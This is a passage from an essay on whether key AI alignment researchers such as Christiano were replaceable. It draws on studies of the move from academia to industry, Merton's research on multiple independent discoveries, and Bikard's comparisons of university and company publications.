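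Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that the papers researchers wrote after moving to the private sector tended to be less novel and have less impact. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of this literature, the data covered 143,000 researchers.

Both results mean that an employer can change what a researcher produces, or at least what the public sees of it. They also show how unusual OpenAI was before 2021, when Christiano, Amodei and Irving published nearly all their main results there, along with some of the code. A typical company might have kept RLHF secret or patented it, and fewer people could have used it.

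The averages don't predict what these men would have done, because companies don't hire at random. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than those ten years in with average citations. People near the peak of their early success may well produce less novel research afterwards, wherever they work.

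### When two groups find the same thing

None of these studies examines whether somebody else would have made the discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton did, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber analyzed 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton concluded that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if news of the first discovery hadn't stopped them from finishing.

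Merton still thought there were great scientists. He counted at least 32 discoveries by Lord Kelvin that others also made. Each would have happened without Kelvin, but it took about 30 other people to make them all. On this view, Christiano could be replaceable for any one of his papers and still very hard to replace across all of them.

Merton collected cases of multiple discovery, so his list doesn't show how often a discovery is made only once. Learning from preferences with neural networks looks like a multiple discovery, since groups in Texas and at Berkeley were close behind in 2017. There is no obvious rival for amplification, though one might have stopped working on it after reading Christiano's blog.

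Michaël Bikard uses such coincidences to compare institutions. When a university team and a company team publish the same discovery at about the same time, any difference in how people respond can't be due to the discovery. In *Made in Academia* (2018), he found that inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents than the company's. Most of his cases come from the life sciences, and patent citations are only a rough sign of influence. But if AI engineers behave similarly, fewer companies might have taken up the 2017 experiment if a university had published it with the same results.
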